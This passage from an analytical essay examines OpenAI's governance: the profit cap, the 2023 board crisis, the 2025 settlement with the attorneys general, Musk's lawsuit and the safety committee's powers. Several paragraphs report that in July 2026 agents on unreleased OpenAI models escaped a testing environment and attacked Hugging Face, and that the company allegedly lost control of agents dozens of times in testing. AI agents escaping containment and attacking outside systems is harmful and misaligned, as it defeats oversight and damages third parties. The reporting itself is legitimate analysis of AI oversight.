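Even a cap that lasted would have limited only what investors could take out. Altman had no equity in 2024, so he had no return for it to limit. A company can also become very powerful without approaching a cap, by spending its revenue on computers and staff. According to Lovely, OpenAI was expected to spend $115 billion more than it earned through 2029, which would leave it no profits to cap.

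The cap may still have helped by reducing pressure from investors on managers. Investors who expect unlimited gains have more reason to demand speed than investors whose returns are capped. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later sued it, testified in 2026 that its investment deals of 2019 and 2021 had not troubled him because returns were capped, as The Mendocino Voice reported. He had an interest in making that distinction, since his lawsuit challenged what came later. But the first investors' cap was so high that for years it can hardly have made them less eager for profit.

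Shklar's argument about zeal points to another gap in the profit cap, since managers may also misuse power out of ambition, rivalry or sincere belief in their mission. Limiting investors' profits does nothing about these motives. By her standard, the cap reduces one temptation but does not check managers' power.

Ordinary shares create a new problem because the Foundation's wealth now rises and falls with OpenAI's share price. Under the cap, the nonprofit would also have profited from an enormous success, but modest changes in the company's value would not have affected it. Critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy want the Foundation to spread its assets beyond one company in case AI valuations collapse. Diversifying would also make it easier for the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release, because the Foundation would lose less if the halt frightened investors.

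## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power in 2023?

Restraining OpenAI's managers was the job of the nonprofit's board, not the profit cap. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five days later he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving.

### The board and its powers

The nonprofit had no shareholders, so nobody outside elected its directors. The directors chose their own successors, could remove one another by majority vote, and could dismiss the chief executive without proving misconduct. They also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered because Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI.

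The board had six members in November 2023. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, Greg Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors with no equity in the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

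Any four directors could act. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but saw no chance of it until several directors had left in quick succession and most of those who remained were not obviously Altman's friends. The board had the legal power all along, but whether anyone could use it depended on who happened to be on the board.

### From Friday to Wednesday

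On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They said in OpenAI's announcement (2023) that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, but they gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He quit that day, and three more people followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

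The directors had not warned Microsoft. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, asked them why they had fired Altman and got no clear answer, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He feared that many employees would leave. Within 24 hours, The American Bazaar reported, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues.

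Over the weekend, the remaining directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, as Sutskever confirmed in testimony covered by Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He opposed the proposal, but recalled that the other directors were more receptive and that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other.

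Murati was pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Late that Sunday night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group, and Microsoft indicated that every OpenAI employee could have a job there.

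On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal led by Thrive Capital that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale in doubt.

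The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, though neither got his board seat back at first. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

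### What the inquiry and the witnesses added

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to examine the dismissal and in December hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had given their reasons accurately on 17 November, but had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. It also found that they had acted hurriedly, without notifying important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

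Those findings are consistent, since a board may lawfully dismiss someone it has no duty to dismiss. But the summary did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors. OpenAI's board nonetheless declared full confidence in him, and he returned to the board, which also added three new directors.

Toner gave her answer in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. According to Fortune (2024), she said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and "in some cases" lied outright to the board. Her main example was the launch of ChatGPT, which she said the board had learned about on Twitter. Two years later she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that the news came from social media. But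 in Business Insider's account, excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she heard about the launch when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both accounts, management had not told her. She also cited Altman's "manipulation of board processes" and complaints from two members of his management team.

Sutskever confirmed under oath that he wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In recorded testimony, Murati said she was concerned that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive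 the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

Several witnesses described the same pattern, but their accounts were not fully independent. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo had come from Murati. He had not thought to speak to several colleagues whom the memo named as witnesses, and he had not checked Murati's claims about why Altman left an earlier job before passing them on. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Toner's complaints about the board's own dealings with Altman do not depend on Murati, so they are better evidence of whether he resisted oversight.

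The witnesses and WilmerHale also seem to disagree about safety. McCauley testified that she had come to doubt whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. One section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, should go before the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever now says he knew this only secondhand. The accounts may be compatible, because the directors could have thought no particular product was dangerous and still worried that they would not hear about one that was.

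Outsiders cannot settle these points because OpenAI has published only the summary. OODAloop (2024) said WilmerHale submitted a report that OpenAI kept private, but Tech Brew, citing The New Yorker, says the inquiry never produced a written report. If so, the evidence behind OpenAI's declaration of confidence may exist only in lawyers' notes and the memories of people they briefed. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman. When Sutskever gave his deposition in October 2025, lawyers had the memo, but Musk's side had not received it.

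### How others reversed a valid decision

The directors kept their legal authority throughout. No court or shareholder overruled them, and Altman could return only because they agreed. Reuters reported that Sutskever himself voted to reinstate Altman. But by then, refusing would probably have left the directors in charge of an almost empty company.

The staff could leave for a competitor because California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. A company that trains AI models depends heavily on a few hundred people who know how to do it, and a nonprofit that controls the company cannot make them stay. The staff's motives were probably mixed. Some were loyal to Altman, some doubted the competence of directors who would not explain themselves, and the share sale gave many a financial reason to want the previous leadership back. The signatures alone do not show how much each motive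 mattered. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his own equity. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

Resigning is normally risky for an employee who doesn't know whether colleagues will follow or whether anyone will hire them all. Microsoft, which already had the necessary computers, removed much of that risk by offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Employees could then carry out their letter's threat to resign with far less risk, so the directors had to take it seriously. The offer had drawbacks for Microsoft, however. Nadella testified about "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire, and said that he had wanted to keep the team together and out of the hands of competitors.

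Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella testified that he had made sure of access to the intellectual property the partnership produced. If OpenAI had collapsed, he said, "It all just doesn't disappear." This weakened the directors' last resort, which was to let the company fail. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the board that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in substance, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, since a board that must never let its company fail can always be threatened with failure. But much of the work would have continued at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any say over it.

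A merger with another developer might have offered a way out, but Microsoft may have been able to block that too. Tech Brew reports that Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had pressed for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's Charter. It would have required OpenAI to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely and to help that rival instead. According to Amodei's notes, he discovered as the 2019 investment deal closed that Microsoft had gained a veto over any such merger. The notes are his own account, and he now competes with OpenAI.

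The directors added to their difficulties by explaining so little. They had Sutskever's 52-page memo, yet neither Nadella nor Shear could get the evidence out of them. Some of the secrecy had a purpose. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and he sent it by self-deleting email because he feared a leak. Secrecy let four people act before Altman could organise against them, but it also meant that on Friday evening they had no allies outside the board who understood why they had done it.

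The same parties then had some influence over who joined the board. In texts shown at the trial, Altman and Nadella discussed new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them.

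### Did the structure fail?

The plainest reading is that nonprofit control was weaker than it looked and did not hold when enforcing it became difficult. The directors had undisputed authority and no shares to protect, but their decision against a powerful chief executive lasted less than a week. People with no legal power over the board got the decision reversed and most of the directors replaced.

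Defenders of the outcome can fairly answer that the staff were a check too. Shklar wanted associations strong enough to resist those in charge, and it would be odd for someone who fears power to wish that 770 employees had been helpless before four directors. But the employees' revolt protected the chief executive, and it aligned with their own financial interests and Microsoft's. The people OpenAI's systems might harm had no part in it. If a future chief executive wanted to release a dangerous but profitable model, staff with large shareholdings might well take the chief executive's side again.

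On this reading, someone who distrusts managers needs to look beyond the charter to who can hire the staff, who owns the computers and who keeps the technology if the company fails. The kind of power the board uses also matters. Dismissing Altman was more like deposing a king than like Parliament's routine refusals to grant him money. The board had the legal power to intervene over a single product or contract, but directors cannot block a launch they learn about only afterwards.

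### Did the directors mishandle a sound structure?

On a kinder view, the structure gave the directors the power they needed and they used it badly. WilmerHale's criticisms of the process support this view, as does Sutskever's statement that it was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". More capable directors could have checked the memo's claims with the people named in it and heard Altman's reply. They could also have found a successor who already knew the reasons for the firing, and had a statement with examples ready for Friday evening. Altman would probably have had somewhat less support if the board had prepared better.

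A fuller explanation of Altman's dismissal might still not have persuaded OpenAI's staff. Murati had supplied most of the evidence, but she pushed for his return. Sutskever had written the memo and voted for the dismissal, but he changed sides within days. In 2026 he told the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", as ABC7 News reported. If the two executives who knew the case best preferred Altman to the collapse of the company, the other 700 employees might have too. More careful preparation would also have been risky, because each person consulted could have alerted Altman.

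Even if this reading is right, it would do little to reassure a liberal of fear, because a check that works only with unusually skilled directors depends on their personal qualities, much as an unchecked manager's restraint depends on his. Madison designed his checks for ordinary people. A board of ordinary people would need its own lawyers and staff, and a way to get information without going through the chief executive. OpenAI's new board adopted a whistleblower hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new committees in 2024. These may help directors learn more, but they do not change the staff's freedom to leave or an investor's rights to the technology.

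### Was the board itself an unchecked power?

Critics of the directors can apply liberal distrust to the board itself. Four people who answered to no electorate dismissed the head of a company with hundreds of employees without giving him a hearing. They declined to explain their reasons even to the chief executive they had just appointed, and within two days they were discussing a merger with a competitor. They may have acted in good faith, as Taylor said the review found, but under liberal distrust good intentions earn them no credit either.

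The board was not neutral either. Before the dismissal, Toner had published an article that, as Sutskever recalled it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate", discussed her possible departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. So directors on each side had considered removing someone on the other, and the outcome depended on who could get four votes. None of this shows that Toner voted for the wrong reasons, but outsiders could not find out whether she had, because nobody could require the board to explain itself within those five days. State attorneys general usually work through investigations and lawsuits, which take months.

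This criticism can be overstated. Any company's board can dismiss its chief executive, and this one had no power to jail, fine or silence anybody. It was also weak in practice, since staff and Microsoft got its decision reversed within days. But the board's weakness did not make it accountable. Staff and Microsoft wanted Altman back, and they had no duty to ask whether he had misled the board or whether the public was safer with him in charge.

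Someone who distrusts both managers and guardians therefore has no reason to welcome a victory by either side. If the directors had won, OpenAI would have been controlled by four people who had explained almost nothing. Altman's return left it with a chief executive whom the board, the only body able to dismiss him, had tried and failed to remove. A better arrangement would do two things that OpenAI's 2023 structure did not. It would require directors to give their evidence promptly to someone independent of both sides, and it would prevent a mass departure of employees to an investor from reversing a dismissal that this person upheld.

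## Who controls OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring, and who can enforce its terms?

OpenAI's nonprofit kept its legal power over the company after the 2023 crisis, but Altman had been considering how to end that power since at least February 2022, when he shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft. One of the plan's objectives was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the plan in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The plan gave "private benefit risk" as the reason, which seems to mean the risk of breaking the rule that a charity may not serve private interests.

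### How a plan to end nonprofit control became a settlement

OpenAI published a plan of this kind in December 2024. A public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion, but would have no more say than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign run by a former OpenAI employee and members of advocacy groups.

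The plan would have weakened the nonprofit and ended nearly all state oversight of OpenAI's business, because attorneys general police charities but have much less say over ordinary companies. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after press reports of the plan. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, was already investigating.

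The plan's opponents had different motives. Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta in a letter of 12 December 2024 to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit, as The Markup (2025) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Musk, who owned another competitor, was suing. Not For Private Gain published an open letter in April 2025, and a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI and several former employees also pressed the attorneys general. A liberal of fear need not mind that some objectors were rivals, since Madison wanted competing ambitions to check one another, but a rival stops objecting once it has nothing to gain.

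On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's managers may also have had their own reason to keep the nonprofit in control. In February the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk, and described such rights as a common way for founders to entrench themselves.

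The campaigners at Not For Private Gain still objected. They wrote to the attorneys general that month that a nonprofit that managed the business could make the company put the mission first, but one with only a controlling shareholder's powers could not. The attorneys general's oversight would shrink too, because they supervise only what the nonprofit itself does. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta on 15 May that many of the legal arguments in a petition against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

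OpenAI settled with California and Delaware in October 2025. Its memorandum of understanding with California is dated 27 October, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection on similar terms the next day. The two attorneys general did not endorse the restructuring but agreed not to oppose it, on conditions that Not For Private Gain counted as 20 concessions. The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the abandoned plan and the outcome.

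| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What power does the nonprofit have over the company? | It manages the company | A minority shareholder's votes | It appoints the directors and can block unsafe releases |
| What can the attorneys general supervise? | The nonprofit's management of the company | Almost nothing in the company | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the agreed terms |
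| Does the nonprofit decide what happens to AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from safety decisions |

### The Foundation's powers over the company

The OpenAI Foundation owns a special class of shares called Class N. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds those shares. The board can also remove them.

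Other shareholders also have some power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, which read the company's charter, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can dismiss a director, but the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025 the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares and the others held 74 per cent. Assuming one vote per share, the others would have needed nine-tenths of their votes to reach two-thirds, which was impossible without Microsoft. If they had succeeded, the Foundation would still have chosen the replacement. This threat to the Foundation's control is small for now, but it grows as new share issues reduce the Foundation's percentage.

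The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, or amend its governance guidelines. It needs the same approval to create new shares that vote on directors, with exceptions mainly for acquisitions. Investors can therefore dilute the Foundation's shareholding but cannot easily dilute its power to appoint directors.

On safety and security, the company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule is much stricter than the balancing of interests ordinarily required of public benefit corporations. It also removes a legal excuse for approving a dangerous launch, because a director who opposed one in 2026 would not have to fear a claim that he had neglected investors.

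The company's directors may balance the mission against profit on questions outside safety, so somebody has to decide which questions are about safety. Delaying a model because it might help hackers is plainly a safety decision. Doubling spending on computers, lobbying against a safety law or shortening testing could count as business, strategy or safety. Not For Private Gain faults the rule for not explicitly covering matters such as lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

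The settlement also ended the old board's authority over AGI, which in principle would have let the nonprofit keep such a system off the market. Not For Private Gain called the loss "poignant" because OpenAI had created its commercial arm to fund a technology that a nonprofit would govern.

### How a release decision reaches the committee

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews what a powerful model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation about releasing it. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and may reject the advice. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

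The settlement strengthened this last stage by requiring the company to sign a contract that gives the Foundation's committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions. The committee can order precautions, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The committee's power to stop a model is closer to Parliament's habit of refusing to grant money than to the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. The committee can stop one model without removing anyone, so employees would have less reason to revolt and a chief executive would have no job to win back. A halt could still be very expensive, and a committee that feared the consequences might approve a release with conditions. The committee's right to stop a model doesn't show that it has ever done so.

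The chair of the committee must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, held the post before the restructuring and kept it. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives everything the directors receive, including safety information. In 2022 OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch only after it had happened. Kolter's access makes a repeat less likely but doesn't rule one out, because managers who kept something from the company's directors would also be keeping it from him.

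The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee could use this right to have models tested independently. Not For Private Gain questioned whether part-time directors alone could oversee a company with thousands of employees, and called for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts.

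The power to halt a release also comes late in a model's development. In July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not released those models to the public, so a veto over release would not have stopped the attack. The committee's remit does cover model development, and it could in principle have ordered tighter testing, but only if it had known about the weakness in advance.

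### Nine directors on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The settlement gave the Foundation one year to have a second director who was not on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the settlement's first year, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. It also suggests that OpenAI timed the appointment to improve its image after the Hugging Face attack.

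Appointing Christiano may also have been easier for OpenAI than the wording of the California memorandum suggests. The memorandum promised that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this meant a sitting director would give up a company seat. OpenAI instead added a newcomer and left the shared directors in place. Delaware's version requires only two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and Christiano plainly counts as one of them.

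Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would have to persuade at least four of those nine to reach the six votes the Foundation needs to remove one of the company's directors or refuse a sale. Kolter's committee can act on safety without the whole board, but the memorandum lets every member except the chair sit on both boards.

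Sharing directors has some advantages, since they know the business and cannot easily claim that the other board withheld information from them. On safety, both boards have the same legal duty to consider only the mission, so a director does not have to switch loyalties between meetings. Taylor wrote that the Foundation "remains in control" and called the new structure the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry.

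Not For Private Gain called the outcome much better than the December 2024 plan, but warned that even conscientious directors would find it hard to keep the two roles apart. If most of them were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's right to appoint directors would be "effectively meaningless" as a check on the company and would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen went further in a statement that Not For Private Gain cites, calling the arrangement impermissible because it subordinated the nonprofit to the for-profit.

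The terms do not fully support Weissman's objection, because they give the Foundation vetoes that no ordinary shareholder has. The worry about loyalty is harder to answer. The settlement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent of management, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. Shared directors must take yearly training in their duties to the mission from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. These arrangements do not prove that anyone has put profit first, but they do mean that the Foundation has few people of its own whose careers and reputations do not also depend on the company.

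The Foundation has real legal control, but on most questions the people who exercise that control are also subject to it. A liberal of fear would look for the exceptions, who are currently Kolter, Christiano and the two attorneys general.

### Who could undo the terms?

Terminating the California memorandum requires the written consent of both the Foundation and the attorney general. This answers Hobbes's objection better than the profit cap did, because OpenAI cannot end the promise without the agreement of an outside party it cannot replace.

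The memorandum's protections are less firm, because most of the Foundation's powers last only while it holds the Class N shares. Under the memorandum, the decision to give up those shares is "in the control of the NFP Board", where the shared directors have nine votes. Charity law would still require those directors to show that giving up control served the mission, and an attorney general could sue them if they could not.

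The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, a weakening of the Class N shares or a move out of the state. The 21 days begin only once the notice includes all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay for any experts the attorney general hires. The notice requirement does not give the state a veto, however. Jennings's review of the original restructuring took more than a year, so 21 days would probably be enough only to ask a court for a delay.

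The Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that nears AGI first, and will help it. This promise has weaker protection than the other commitments. The settlement requires the company to publish the Charter as the principles by which it pursues its mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

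### What outsiders can see

The memorandum's main terms are public, including the committee's power to halt a release, but the details of that power are harder to find. They depend partly on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain reviewed the settlement. They also depend on the contract with the company, which the memorandum requires OpenAI to send to the attorney general but not to publish.

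OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. These meetings regularly give the state information about the company that it lacked before, but only what OpenAI chooses to share. By late 2026, Bonta was complaining in court that the company had withheld information.

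### The attorneys general

Humanity as a whole cannot hire a lawyer to enforce OpenAI's promise to benefit it, but Delaware law makes the state's attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Attorney General Jennings's office accepts that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", so an official elected only by Delaware's voters represents billions of people who cannot vote there.

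Jennings and Bonta can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, for instance by keeping company directors who undermine the mission or by approving a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Jennings told the Financial Times after the settlement that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes about the California memorandum.

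Attorneys general meet most of the definition of an outside enforcer, since OpenAI did not choose them and they have legal rights against it. Their incentives are mixed, because an elected official gains from protecting the public against a feared company, but California also gains from OpenAI's success. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and growth, and its first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which announced the settlement, lists that commitment alongside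 safety and the protection of charitable assets.

Bonta nevertheless opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information. On 16 November Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint describes the company's answers to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which quotes it by way of CyberScoop.

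Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

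The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's law against unfair competition. A state could bring claims like these against a company that had never had a nonprofit parent. They are evidence that an outsider can take OpenAI to court, but weaker evidence about whether the 2025 terms would hold up there. California was not the only state to act. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without third-party oversight. Florida had no part in the settlement.

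### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Private people can rarely enforce a charity's promises. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who works for his companies, asked Bonta to let them sue as relators, private parties who bring a case with the attorney general's permission. Bonta's office refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk also argued that he could sue on his own behalf because he had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020.

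Musk's main claim was that his gifts to OpenAI created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI could use the money only for a stated charitable purpose. He said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring before a trial and indicated that the case would depend on whether such a trust existed.

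OpenAI argued that a donor has no standing, the legal right to sue, once he has given the money away, and that Musk also lacked it because he gave through intermediary funds that legally owned the donations. The judge rejected both arguments in January 2026. California's Supreme Court had held in 1964 that people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust, and not only the attorney general, may sue, partly because leaving all enforcement to one office was impractical. The judge held that a donor who attached conditions to his gift has such an interest, and that excluding everyone who gives through intermediaries would leave many charitable trusts with less enforcement.

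Her ruling makes donors a possible second kind of outside enforcer, but only if they can show that they gave for a specific purpose. Few people were ever in a position to give to OpenAI on those terms. The people its systems might harm still have no way to sue over the mission.

Musk asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and unwind the restructuring. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury of nine decided after about 90 minutes that he had sued too late, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jurors found he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop after answering the questions about timing, so nobody decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

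The time limit matters beyond Musk's case because corporate structures often weaken gradually. OpenAI added a capped-profit partnership in 2019, moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it, licensed technology to Microsoft and then proposed to end nonprofit control. Musk said he could not have understood the full change before 2023. The jury disagreed, perhaps rightly, since Altman had sent him the partnership's terms in 2018. But a donor who sues after the first small change may have little harm to show, and waiting for a larger change may mean missing the deadline.

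The trial uncovered information that voluntary disclosure had not. In November 2017, Brockman and Altman were assuring Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, but Brockman wrote privately that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If OpenAI changed form three months later, he added, "it was a lie". The judge thought the notes could suggest an intent to deceive, though a jury might have read them as Brockman arguing with himself. Outsiders saw them only because a wealthy rival sued.

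Her order also confirms a press report, which OpenAI had not acknowledged, about the profit cap. Microsoft could collect up to $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and $60 billion on its 2023 investment, with the last limit rising by 20 per cent a year from January 2025. The three limits total $92 billion, which matches the target in Microsoft's internal documents, so that target seems to have been the cap.

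Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary covering events up to 10 August, reported that he had not yet filed a notice of appeal. The first verdict did not end the case because his antitrust claims were still before the same court, and the judge had not granted his request for a separate judgment that he could appeal immediately. She had also appointed a mediator, so the parties might settle everything in private.

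The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of what companies tell investors, would gain a larger role if OpenAI sold shares to the public. It could punish OpenAI for misleading investors about the Foundation's powers, but its job is to protect investors, and it could not make the company honour its mission.

### Has any of it held under pressure?

In 2024 OpenAI wanted to end nonprofit control and had a commercial reason to do so, but it gave up the plan. The attorneys general had the power to obstruct the deal, which OpenAI needed to complete to keep its investors. This is the best evidence so far that something outside the company can make it give up a plan it has a commercial reason to pursue. The restraint came from charity law and two elected officials, though other people were also suing and campaigning at the time.

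The negotiated terms have a shorter record. OpenAI has kept the easy ones, such as adding a second separate director before the deadline. The hardest one to honor would be a committee's power to block the release of a finished model, because most of the directors who hold that power also govern the company that wants to sell the model. If they failed to use it, only an attorney general could clearly sue them, and Bonta's experience suggests that he would first have to fight for the documents.

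## What does public benefit corporation status oblige an AI company to do?

OpenAI's duties on safety come mostly from its settlement with two attorneys general. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same power over it. But both are Delaware public benefit corporations, a form created in 2013 that any for-profit company can adopt if its shareholders agree.

### What the statute requires

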